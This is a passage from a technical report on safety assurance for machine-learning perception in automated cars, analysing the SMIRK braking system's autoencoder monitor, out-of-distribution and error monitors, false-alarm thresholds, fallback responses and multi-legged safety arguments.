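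5. If the detection passes every check, SMIRK brakes with full force.

The autoencoder runs only after YOLOv5 has found a pedestrian, so it cannot catch one that YOLOv5 missed. If it flags a detection as novel, SMIRK does not brake, so a false alarm on a real pedestrian has the same effect as missing that pedestrian.

When YOLOv5 misses a pedestrian, the radar has still detected an object on a collision course. SMIRK does not treat this mismatch as a warning, because the object could be an animal or a traffic cone, and Borg and colleagues assume the car has other systems for those. SMIRK would process an overturned trailer no further than step 2.

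The developers also made SMIRK ignore an object in all later images once the autoencoder has rejected it. This helps prevent ghost braking, because a shape that looks odd in one image cannot pass as a pedestrian in the next. But it also means that SMIRK continues to ignore a wrongly rejected pedestrian when the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. The rule also depends on the scene containing only one object. *PCICF* (2025) has since extended SMIRK's data to scenes with several pedestrians, where a tracking error could transfer a rejection from one object to another.

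### The argument under AMLAS

Borg and colleagues built the safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning components. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument written in GSN. The method requires 34 items, including specifications, datasets, test results and the arguments.

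In the requirements stage, Borg and colleagues offer the autoencoder as the solution for the claim that SMIRK rejects unfamiliar input. In the deployment stage, they use it to support the claim that SMIRK will remain safe in use. For that stage, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls for evidence that the system will identify any erroneous behaviour that could violate a safety requirement, and that it will respond acceptably. Borg and colleagues support both claims with their "safety cage", which consists of the autoencoder and the rule checks. When the cage detects erroneous behaviour, SMIRK withholds the brakes and leaves control to the driver. Hodge and colleagues expect OOD detection to be a vital part of such safety cages.

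The evidence supports only part of the claim about monitoring, because a missed pedestrian also violates a safety requirement and nothing in SMIRK monitors for missed pedestrians. A sounder argument would claim only that the safety cage catches false detections, and would rely on YOLOv5's test results and the driver for protection against missed pedestrians.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticizes AMLAS for focusing on assurance during development. SMIRK's safety case has the same emphasis, since only five of the 34 items belong exclusively to the deployment stage.

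### What the autoencoder removed

The developers generated all their images in the simulator, using eight pedestrian figures and five basic shapes. They used each figure and shape in only one dataset, so the verification data contained none that had been used in development.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
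| Internal tests | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

YOLOv5 alone made too many false detections when tested on the new shapes. The developers had set its confidence threshold so that it made false detections in 0.1% of the validation images, the most that their requirements allowed. With the same threshold, the rate within 80 metres of the car was 0.42% in the internal tests and 0.21% in the verification data. Adding the autoencoder brought the rate far below the limit in both.

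In the internal tests, the autoencoder removed more than 20 false detections within 80 metres for every correct one it lost. False detections in that range fell from 444 to 13, and missed pedestrians rose from 173 to 193.

The verification data gave the opposite result. False detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. SMIRK lost about nine correct detections for every false one it removed. All the lost detections were within 50 metres of the car.

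The autoencoder rejected every remaining shape. The 23 false detections left were boxes around real pedestrians, so braking would have been the right response, but the boxes overlapped too little with the correct ones to count as correct.

The nine-to-one ratio depends on the mix of images, and about 97% of the verification images showed a pedestrian. With ten times as many cubes and pyramids, the autoencoder might have removed about 3,000 false detections for the same loss. On a real road, the ratio would depend on how often YOLOv5 mistook other objects for pedestrians. The hazard ratings also support using the autoencoder to some extent, because a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. That reasoning would not apply to a car without an attentive driver.

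### Whether SMIRK still met its requirements

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements on the verification data. The table shows the four that concern detection errors.

| Measure | Limit in the results | YOLOv5 alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
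| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met the limit on false detections only with the autoencoder. The limit on missed pedestrians was loose enough that SMIRK still met it when misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. A developer who checked only whether SMIRK passed would not notice this almost 18-fold increase.

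The results in the last row use a limit of 3%, but the written requirement allows only 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss. YOLOv5 alone meets both limits, while SMIRK with the autoencoder meets only the 3% limit.

The misses also came in runs. SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2% of images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of the sequences would have contained two or more, but 2.3% did. A system that tolerates single-frame misses, like that of Gauerhof and colleagues, would have little protection against such runs.

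### The construction worker

Of the 2,762 detections that the autoencoder removed, 2,546 were of men, 203 of children and 13 of women. Borg and colleagues report the results by group rather than by individual figure, but the only man in the verification data was the construction worker, so all 2,546 lost detections of men were of this one figure, which was not in the autoencoder's training data.

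The woman and the child were also absent from the autoencoder's training data, so absence alone does not explain the difference. The construction worker's clothes were probably less like those of the training figures. If so, the autoencoder worked as designed by rejecting an input unlike its training data. But YOLOv5 had identified the man correctly, so the novelty caused no problem until the autoencoder flagged it. A test of F1 would expose this weakness.

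Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, 249 were of the child and at most 87 of the woman, which leaves at least 2,591 for the construction worker. Each pedestrian figure went through the same 616 scenarios, so each should account for about 30,700 images at this range. SMIRK therefore missed the construction worker in about 8.4% of them, more than the 7% that the requirements allow for pedestrians overall.

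SMIRK must also identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues looked for groups on which it performed poorly and singled out children, for whom SMIRK still met the limits, with 0.81% missed within 50 metres. Their log of erroneous behaviour covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's problems at close range, but not the construction worker. A safety case should report error rates for each group with the monitor switched on, because the monitor can change which group has the highest error rate.

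Adding the construction worker to the training data would probably solve the problem for that figure, but it would not show how the autoencoder would treat other unfamiliar pedestrians, such as someone in a wheelchair or under an umbrella.

### Grey shapes as unknown objects

The unknown objects in these tests were very simple. *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, a web page from AI Sweden, which hosts the data, describes the five shapes as grey. In the dataset, each crosses the road at a right angle and a constant 4 metres per second. A dog, a rolling tyre or a road sign with a person on it would be a much harder test, because it may share more features with a pedestrian.

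The developers included cylinders, one of the five shapes, in the development data and found this essential for YOLOv5 to learn to tell pedestrians from shapes. They also chose the autoencoder's threshold so that it would reject about as many validation images as there were outliers among them. The cubes and pyramids in the verification data were new, but they closely resembled objects the developers had already prepared for.

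Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator limits such examples, because nothing appears in a scene unless someone adds it. They also gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes the signature of a simple sphere, and they note that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

Even these shapes exposed two weaknesses of the autoencoder. At first, the developers gave it the whole camera image. This seemed promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a shape changed the average reconstruction error too little for the autoencoder to reject it. The background dominated the average, as it did with the small objects in Sämann and Gross's street scenes. The developers then tried three ways of cutting out the detected object, and stretching the contents of its bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

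The autoencoder's other weakness was that it could not reliably separate cylinders from pedestrians at close range. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a lack of close-up training images, and they switched the autoencoder off for objects less than 10 metres away. A car approaching a stationary object at more than 9 km/h reaches the four-second limit before it is within 10 metres, so switching the autoencoder off mainly matters for objects that appear suddenly in front of the car. For those, only YOLOv5 and the rule checks protect against ghost braking.

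### What the case establishes

The system tests provide the most direct evidence that SMIRK works as a whole. Borg and colleagues ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, choosing them so that every pair of conditions, such as a given distance and speed, occurred at least once. They then repeated each scenario with random changes of up to 10%.

In all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK braked at the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds. It avoided a collision in 23 of them, and in the other two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It took at most 51.6 milliseconds to process an image, about half the time available at ten images a second. This maximum is better evidence for F4 than an average would be, although a car's own computer might be slower.

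These tests were too few to reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the pedestrian scenarios and their four variations, and SMIRK passed all eight. If it wrongly rejected him in 8.4% of independent encounters, it would still have about an even chance of passing all eight. Similarly, 26 independent tests without ghost braking would show with 99% confidence only that SMIRK brakes for fewer than about 16% of such shapes. The variations were close copies of the original scenarios, so the actual evidence is weaker.

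The verification of YOLOv5 and the autoencoder was stronger. Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on figures and shapes the developers had held out. Holding these out exposed the losses. If the developers had split the images at random, the construction worker would have appeared in the training data, and the autoencoder would probably have accepted him in the tests.

RISE, the Swedish research institute that led the project, limits the safety case to the risks that machine learning introduces. The case assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, and it provides no assurance for third-party tools. RISE also forbids the use of SMIRK in real vehicles. AI Sweden goes too far in calling the argument and its 34 items "proof" that the machine learning component achieved its safety goals.

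The safety case shows that, in this simulator, an autoencoder can stop a braking system from reacting to a few simple objects it was not trained on. The drawback was small for pedestrians who resembled those in the training data and large for the construction worker.

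## From a flag to a safe response

SMIRK's autoencoder rejected a construction worker whom the object detector had identified correctly. A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and accept a familiar-looking image that the perception system misinterprets. Before developers choose a threshold, they have to decide whether a flag should mean that the input is new or that the output is probably wrong. They also have to decide what the car does after a flag.

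### Novel inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should flag wrong outputs. In their terms, a network's model scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly, and out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection looks for inputs outside that set. Novelty depends only on the training data, but each network has its own scope, which can change when developers retrain it.

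Nobody can say exactly how much an image must change before it counts as novel. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. At the first step, a perfect novelty detector would reject about four correct outputs for every wrong one if the brightened images count as novel, and would accept a wrong output for about one image in five if they count as ordinary.

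Their main experiment simulated a perfect novelty detector. They took three sets of small images and paired each with nine other sets. Some of these sets showed unknown classes. The others contained altered images, which were either brightened, blurred or pixelated, or changed slightly to fool the network. With two networks, this made 54 tests. Because the researchers knew which set each image came from, they could flag every added image and no ordinary one. In most of the tests with unknown classes, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. In the tests with altered images, it missed a larger share and also flagged many correct outputs.

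The 7% depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network gets 5% of ordinary images wrong and every novel image wrong, and a detector flags all the novel images and no others. With 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 novel images, the detector misses 500 of 10,500 errors, or about 5%. With 10,000 ordinary and 100 novel images, it misses 500 of 600, or about 83%. Novel inputs are presumably much rarer on the road than in these tests, so a novelty detector would miss a larger share of the errors there, though the ones it caught might still be the more dangerous ones.

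Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The monitor that caught the largest share of errors did not catch the largest share of novel images, so a novelty benchmark is a poor guide to choosing a monitor for F1. None of the images were road scenes, and for most monitors the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on the test data, which a developer could not do.

One of their suggestions, which takes almost no extra work, is to fit a monitor without the few training images that the network still gets wrong. Developers usually use all the training images. Leaving those few out raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, and its flags were correct about as often as before.

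### Leaving the stated domain

A safety engineer could reply that a flag outside the ODD is justified even when the output is correct, because the safety case supports perception's error rate only inside the ODD. Suppose that a car approved for dry roads drives into snow and correctly identifies the first 100 pedestrians. Even if those were independent tests, they would show with 99% confidence only that the car misses fewer than about 4.5% of pedestrians in snow.

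Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, make room for both views. They sort monitors into three categories:

- ODD monitors check the operating conditions, often with explicit rules about position or speed that engineers can verify.
- OOD monitors look for inputs that lie inside the ODD but differ from the training data.
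- OMS monitors look for signs of error in the network's internal values or outputs.

Under this scheme, softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance are all OMS scores, although most of the literature calls them OOD detectors.

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the permitted range of positions and angles. The OOD monitor measured simple properties of the image, such as brightness and edge content. The OMS monitor checked whether values from the network's last layer fell within the ranges recorded for correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The table's figures are all shares of the whole test set, and the fourth column shows what a monitor would catch by raising the same number of flags at random.

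| Monitor | Images flagged | Errors caught | Errors caught by random flags | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 31.1% |

The OMS monitor caught about twice as many errors as random flags would have, while the other two were barely better than chance. Together, the three monitors missed about half of the errors and flagged 39% of the correct outputs. The monitors caught mostly different errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that they complement one another, but three sets of random flags would also catch mostly different errors. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

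The network was wrong on 22% of the images from outside the permitted range and 20% of those from inside it, so leaving the ODD hardly affected its accuracy. Flagging the outside images with the ODD monitor was still correct, because the safety case makes no claim about them. But presenting those flags as evidence that the monitor detects errors would be misleading.

A second test, on artificially corrupted images, supports the case against relying on novelty. In medium fog, the network's error rate rose only from 20.2% to 26.1%, but the OOD monitor flagged 79% of the images. With a medium level of an effect called frosted blur, the error rate rose to 38.6%, and the monitor missed 85% of the errors. The image properties it measured changed a lot in fog, which did little harm, and much less under the blur, which did more. (Guérin is an author of this paper as well, so it is not fully independent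 support for the earlier one.)

Some inputs are new only as a combination of familiar features. A training set might contain trucks by day, trucks at night and cyclists by day, but no cyclists at night. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis mainly about aviation, Valentin (2022) asks whether such an input should count as OOD if the network handles it well. Valentin proposes leaving randomly chosen combinations out of the training data, retraining the network and testing it on the omitted combinations. If it performs almost as well as a normally trained network, developers have some reason not to flag new combinations. This could prevent many false alarms, but it requires training the network many times.

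A safety case should therefore have one goal for recognising that the car has left its ODD and another for flagging perception errors inside it. Rule checks like the one in the runway test can support the first goal but are weak evidence for the second.

### False alarms per hour

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of perception monitors, includes the common threshold at which a monitor accepts 95% of ordinary frames. This threshold is useful for comparing monitors, but a car could not drive with it. A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, and the monitor would flag 1,800 of them even if all were ordinary.

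Those 1,800 frames add up to three minutes of driving. They could be 1,800 separate alarms or, if they come in runs of 20, 90 alarms of two seconds each. For F3, developers should count alarms as well as frames, since the car responds once to each run. If every flagged frame is a separate alarm, a limit of one false alarm an hour allows one falsely flagged frame in 36,000, a rate of about 0.00003.

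Such a strict threshold can make a good monitor miss most hazardous errors. Suppose the monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and have a mean of 0 for ordinary frames and 3 for frames with a hazardous error. The AUROC is then 0.98. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary frames, the monitor flags 91% of the hazardous ones. With a threshold that allows one false alarm an hour, it flags 15%.

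Confirming a low false alarm rate also takes a lot of driving. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, 4.6 hours without one give 99% confidence that the rate is below one an hour. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 100 hours takes 460 hours without a false alarm. Those hours also have to cover the conditions in the ODD, because driving on a sunny afternoon provides no evidence about the false alarm rate on rainy nights.

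Valentin advises developers to define acceptable error rates, then set the threshold without labelled OOD examples. Valentin also advises them to inspect the flagged training and validation images by hand to find out why each one scored high. This is useful for cars too, since a cluster of false alarms may have one cause, such as low sun, that engineers can fix.

### Averaging over successive frames

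A monitor can reduce false alarms by averaging its score over several frames, because random fluctuations partly cancel out. Developers can then lower the threshold without getting more false alarms than they would without averaging. But the monitor has to wait for the frames, and the fluctuations cancel only to the extent that they are independent between frames.

The table continues the example with normally distributed scores. The monitor averages the scores in successive blocks of frames, and the threshold always allows one false alarm an hour. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the scores of any two frames in a block.

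| Frames per block | Time to fill a block | Hazardous errors caught, independent frames | Hazardous errors caught, correlated frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 99.9% | 31% |
| 10 | 1 s | Practically 100% | 38% |

Averaging over half a second solves the problem if the frames are independent. If they are strongly correlated, the monitor still misses more than 60% of the errors after a full second, which is two thirds of the 1.5 seconds available in the pedestrian-crossing example.

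Real frames are closer to the correlated case, because a tenth of a second later the camera sees nearly the same scene under the same light. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem over longer periods. Developers train a perception network on shuffled images from many trips, but a car will probably encounter only one kind of weather on a given trip. If the network cannot handle that weather, its errors will continue for the whole drive.

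Sinha and colleagues want monitors to distinguish such persistent errors from sporadic ones, which a system may be able to tolerate. Some monitors for object detectors check successive frames for flicker, in which an object repeatedly appears and disappears. This catches sporadic misses but not persistent ones, such as an overturned trailer that the network never detects.

Developers should measure the correlation on recorded drives before they claim any benefit from averaging. They should also choose the threshold on whole drives, using the same averaging as the car, because shuffled images will give a false alarm rate that is too low.

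### Requirements from a risk-coverage curve

A stricter monitor leaves fewer errors unflagged, but it also leaves the car with less perception output to use. The risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. Coverage is the share of outputs that the monitor leaves unflagged, and risk is the share of those outputs that are wrong. Suppose that a network produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong:

| Outputs flagged | Errors among them | Coverage | Risk | Remaining error rate |
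|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 60 | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| 500 | 85 | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |

Risk is a fraction of the unflagged outputs, while the remaining error rate is a fraction of all outputs. A requirement has to specify which one it limits. In this example, the strictest setting would meet a 2% limit on the remaining error rate but not a 2% limit on risk.

Henriksson's doctoral thesis uses the curve to test requirements for segmentation networks, where risk is 1 minus the IoU. Its two example requirements are an IoU of at least 95% for objects within 80 metres and coverage of at least 50%. Without a monitor, the network PSPNet fails the first. With a threshold that cuts its risk to 5%, its coverage is 62% and it passes both. If the first requirement were an IoU of 98%, no threshold would be strict enough, and developers would have to relax the requirement, improve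 the network or restrict the ODD.

This method lets safety engineers accept or reject a detector's threshold. The example is optimistic because its curve comes from the images PSPNet was trained on. The curve also includes all pixels, while the requirement concerns objects within 80 metres. A pedestrian may fill only 0.1% of an image, so a monitor could discard every pixel of that pedestrian with almost no effect on coverage. Developers should therefore set separate coverage requirements for pedestrians and other critical objects at the relevant distances.

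The choice of risk limit can also decide the result. In the tests by Henriksson and colleagues, DeepLab missed the 50% coverage requirement on the A2D2 street scenes at a risk limit of 15%, but would have passed at 15.24%. The researchers treat a dataset as OOD if no threshold meets both the risk and coverage requirements, so A2D2 would then have counted as in-distribution for this network. Only a hazard analysis can justify one limit over the other.

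Henriksson's third example requirement is that in 99% of ten-frame sequences, recorded at ten frames a second, the IoU drops below 80% in no more than two frames. Henriksson had no labelled video with a high enough frame rate to test this. An hour contains 3,600 such sequences end to end, so the requirement allows 36 of them to fail. If all 36 fell within the same minute of fog, the car would have poor perception for most of that minute. A limit on the number of consecutive frames below 80% would prevent this.

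### What the car does after a flag

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot always has to choose some action, whereas an image classifier can decline to answer. They want engineers to design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together. An emergency landing, for example, is not a safe response if a delivery drone comes down on a busy road.

Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of machine-learning monitors end when the monitor raises a flag and don't cover how the system should respond. Camera-based systems usually respond by handing control to a human driver, which can be hazardous if a fast reaction is needed, or by braking hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway. Systems in other fields often switch to a simpler backup controller, but this is difficult for a car because the backup would often need the same perception that has just failed.

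Whether emergency braking helps depends on how many flags are false. Suppose a hazardous perception error occurs once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor catches 90% of these errors but raises one false alarm an hour. Over 1,000 hours, a car that brakes on every flag would average 1,000 unnecessary emergency stops and 0.9 useful ones. If each useful stop prevents a crash, the monitor does more harm than good when more than about one in 1,100 unnecessary stops causes an equally serious crash.

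Slowing down is much less dangerous than stopping when the flag is false. At the braking rate in the pedestrian-crossing example, a car needs one second to slow from 60 to 40 km/h, which shortens its stopping distance from 25 metres to 11. The lower speed also gives the perception system more frames of whatever lies ahead, so slowing down is a sensible first response to a weak or brief flag, followed by a stop if the flag persists. Slowing down helps less if the obstacle is already close.

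The planner can also consider whether an error would be dangerous in the current situation. Ferreira and colleagues describe work by Dreossi and colleagues, who found that an obstacle detector's errors endangered a car only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A car at 30 km/h may not need to react yet to an uncertain object 100 metres away. If the network cannot tell whether an object is a car or a truck, the planner could treat it as a vehicle, since it must not hit either.

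Another sensor can sometimes settle the question. Lidar may show a large object lying across the road even if the camera network labels that area as sky. Ferreira and colleagues consider such checks very powerful for geometric tasks, but of little use for pure classification, such as reading a sign. A simple laser also cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, and a vehicle that stopped for everything its laser detected would hardly be usable. A safety case that relies on a second sensor needs evidence that fog or glare does not disable both sensors at once.

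Software can also try to repair the image, for example by removing haze. The network then works on a reconstruction, so developers would have to test whether the repair ever erases an obstacle.

A remote operator is too slow to respond to a sudden hazard. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in that time. The car would have to slow down or stop by itself first, and the operator could then help it move on. False alarms determine how many operators a company needs. If each of 500 cars raises one false alarm an hour and each call takes two minutes, about 17 operators would be busy on average. In a sudden fog, most of the 500 cars might call at the same time, so they need a fallback that is safe while they wait.

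In the speed-limit example, the car falls back on the limit stored in its map. That limit is most likely to be out of date at roadworks, where unfamiliar signs are probably most common. The car might then drive at 80 km/h past a temporary 30 km/h sign that the monitor had correctly flagged. Testing the stored limits at roadworks, rather than only on ordinary roads, would reveal this problem and would probably lead developers to choose a lower speed there.

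A language model could help a car choose a response by supplying general knowledge, for example that stopping on a railway crossing is worse than driving on. Sinha and colleagues regard large language models as a promising way to help robots cope with new conditions, but note that connecting models trained on text to data such as lidar scans remains difficult. Delay is another problem. If a model took three seconds to choose, a car at 60 km/h would travel 50 metres in that time. The car would need a fast fixed response, such as slowing down, that kept the other options open while the model ran, and the safety case would then rest mainly on that fixed response.

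A car could also reduce how often it needs a fallback by choosing routes and speeds that its training data cover well. In another example from Sinha and colleagues, a drone similarly avoids aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data about its own behaviour.

### Evidence from simulations and incidents

Developers can test the response to a flag in a simulator, but not on recorded images. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study by Haq and colleagues in which simulator tests exposed several safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. They also describe a method by Stocco and colleagues, who run the same simulated drives with and without the monitor and count how many failures it prevents. For F5, developers should also count any new crashes that the responses cause.

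Real incidents can add evidence only if the car recorded enough to show what failed. When a car drives into an obstacle, the monitor's score may never have risen, the flag may have come too late, or the car may have responded badly to a timely flag. These would be failures of F1, F4 and F5 respectively, and they need different remedies. For example, we cannot tell from the 2020 collision with an overturned truck in Taiwan alone whether the car's perception was uncertain beforehand.

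To tell these cases apart, investigators need the monitor's scores, the time of each flag, the car's response and the camera images, all on the same clock. Developers need to save these data even when there is no crash. Sinha and colleagues point out that whole-system failures are extremely rare in a reliable system, even if its learned components often make errors. Crash records alone would give developers very few cases to learn from and would leave out most of the silent failures that did no harm. To find those silent failures, developers also need to save a random sample of unflagged driving and check the perception outputs by hand.

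## How much confidence a monitor adds to the safety case

Before release, a developer has to argue that silent failures, in which the network is wrong and the monitor doesn't flag the input, will be rare. The argument usually combines the network's error rate on novel inputs with the share of novel inputs that the monitor leaves unflagged. If both are 10%, multiplying them gives a silent failure on 1% of novel inputs, but this is correct only if the monitor's misses are independent of the network's errors. A monitor that uses the same features as the network might leave 60% of the network's errors unflagged, and silent failures would then occur on 6% of novel inputs.

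| Of 1,000 novel inputs | Independent | Monitor misses 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong and unflagged | 10 | 60 |
| Right and flagged | 810 | 860 |
| Right and unflagged | 90 | 40 |

The monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 inputs in both cases, so a novelty benchmark would give it the same score. In general,

share of silent failures = share of errors × share of inputs unflagged + covariance

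The covariance is 0 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. If it were 0.09, the monitor would miss all 100 errors and add no confidence to the safety case.

Independence is also a weak requirement, because a monitor that flagged a random 90% of novel inputs would meet it. A good error detector flags wrong outputs more often than right ones, so its misses have a negative covariance with perception errors. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, two of the three monitors barely outperformed random flagging.

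### Two legs for one claim

A developer can also treat the monitor as a second leg of the safety argument. For example, a developer might claim that fewer than 2% of novel inputs end in a silent failure, where the network misreads the input and the monitor doesn't flag it. Tests in which the network misreads fewer than 2% of novel inputs would support this claim. Tests in which the monitor leaves fewer than 2% unflagged would also support it, however badly the network does. Each leg depends on its test images resembling the novel inputs on the road.

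Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, first presented their analysis of how much such a second leg adds. They measure an assessor's doubt, which is the probability that the claim is false. Let *a* be the doubt that remains when a leg's evidence is good and its assumptions are true, and *p* the probability that its assumptions are false. In their 2004 version, Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, so for one leg

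doubt ≤ a × (1 − p) + p

For two similar legs, *p* gives way to *r*, the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false:

doubt ≤ a × (1 − r) + r

With *a* and *p* both at 10%, one leg gives 81% confidence. The second leg's contribution depends on *r*:

| Probability that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% (the product of 10% and 10%) | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
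| 10% | 81% |

Confidence cannot exceed 90% here, because the formula gives two valid legs no more credit than one.

The last row applies when the network and the monitor are tested on the same collection of novel images. If those images misrepresent the road for one leg, they also misrepresent it for the other, so *r* equals *p* and the monitor's leg adds no confidence. A separate collection, made by another team, would lower *r*, though probably not to 1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood argue that finding one assumption false suggests that the engineers understand the problem poorly in general, which should reduce trust in the other assumption too. They cite a study of how physicists worldwide overestimated, for more than a century, the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light.

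Combining very different kinds of evidence can raise confidence more. In another of their examples, a statistical test gives 81% confidence and a mathematical proof gives 90%, and together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. But a learned monitor usually adds more test results rather than a proof.

### Good news that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled the combination of testing and proof in more detail. In their model, the system passes every test, and engineers verify it against its specification. The assessor doesn't know whether the specification is correct, or whether the *oracle* (the procedure that decides if each test result is right) is correct. In perception tests, the oracle is usually a set of labels drawn by people.

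In one example, each leg of the argument alone left a 12% doubt that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and both together left 4.5%. In another, the assessor gave the specification a 20% chance of being wrong. With the same evidence, changing only the assessor's belief about the dependence between specification and oracle errors raised the final doubt from 0.02%, if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, to 9.8%, if it was always wrong in those cases.

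Littlewood and Wright also found cases where good results reduced confidence. After 17,921 tests without a failure, confidence in one system fell from 99.6% to 66.8%. Such a long run of successes could mean either that the system was very reliable or that the oracle was overlooking failures. The probability of a faulty oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%.

Adding a second leg to the argument can also lower confidence when its evidence is favourable. In one example, confidence started at 80%. It rose to 96.6% with successful verification alone and to 99.96% with 10,006 successful tests alone, but to only 96.7% with both. The model assumes that a system always passes verification if the specification is wrong, so a pass also makes a wrong specification more likely. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real assessors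 would encounter the problem.

A long drive without flags may mean that nothing unusual occurred or that the monitor has stopped working. Suppose a working monitor raises one flag every 10,000 km on average, and engineers initially estimate a 1% chance that it is broken. After 50,000 km without a flag, that chance rises to about 60%. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by regularly feeding the monitor stored images it should flag.

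### What the network and the monitor share

Littlewood (2000) writes in *The use of proof in diversity arguments* that claims that different versions of a system fail independently are "not believable". A perception network and its monitor often have more in common than two such versions.

| Shared element | How both can fail | A test that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Neither has learned from a truck on its side | Remove a known class from both training sets, retrain both, and count the unflagged errors on that class |
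| Features | The network gives a strange vehicle the features of an ordinary car, so a distance score stays low | Run a monitor with features of its own on the same errors and compare the misses |
| Sensor | Low sun hides a pedestrian from both | Record drives into low sun, and count unflagged errors with and without a second kind of sensor |
| Labels | Annotators overlook an object, so the test counts neither the error nor the missing flag | Ask a second team to relabel a sample with the help of lidar |

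An ensemble whose members learn from the same data has the first of these weaknesses even when no separate detector is involved.

For each test, developers should report together the shares of the network's errors and of its correct outputs that the monitor left unflagged. If the share is higher for the errors, the monitor did worse than random flagging would have. This comparison does not require many errors. Among 30 independent errors, a monitor that misses 10% would leave about three unflagged, and one that misses 60% would leave about 18.

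### Three hundred novel inputs without a miss

If a monitor flags all of 300 independent novel inputs, its developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of such inputs, because a monitor with a 1% miss rate would have only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging all 300. If the monitor missed one input, the developer would need about 470 inputs to support the same bound.

The bound is looser for the network's errors, which F1 and F2 are about. If the network is wrong on 10% of the 300 inputs, the test contains only 30 errors. If the monitor flags all 30, the test shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 9.5% of errors.

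Both bounds apply only to the population the test inputs came from. Suppose the 300 inputs were fallen branches, loose animals and lost cargo, and that these make up half of the novel objects on the road. The test provides no evidence about the other half, so the overall miss rate could be as high as about 50%. There is no agreed description of the population of unknown inputs, so an assessor cannot check whether a sample is representative.

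More testing does not remove doubt about whether the test inputs represent the road. If an assessor is 80% sure that the 300 inputs do, Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula for one leg gives 76% confidence in the 1% bound. With a million inputs and no misses, confidence would still be at most 80%.

### Rare surprises

Koopman (2018) uses two examples to show why it matters how often each particular surprise occurs. In both, a car encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

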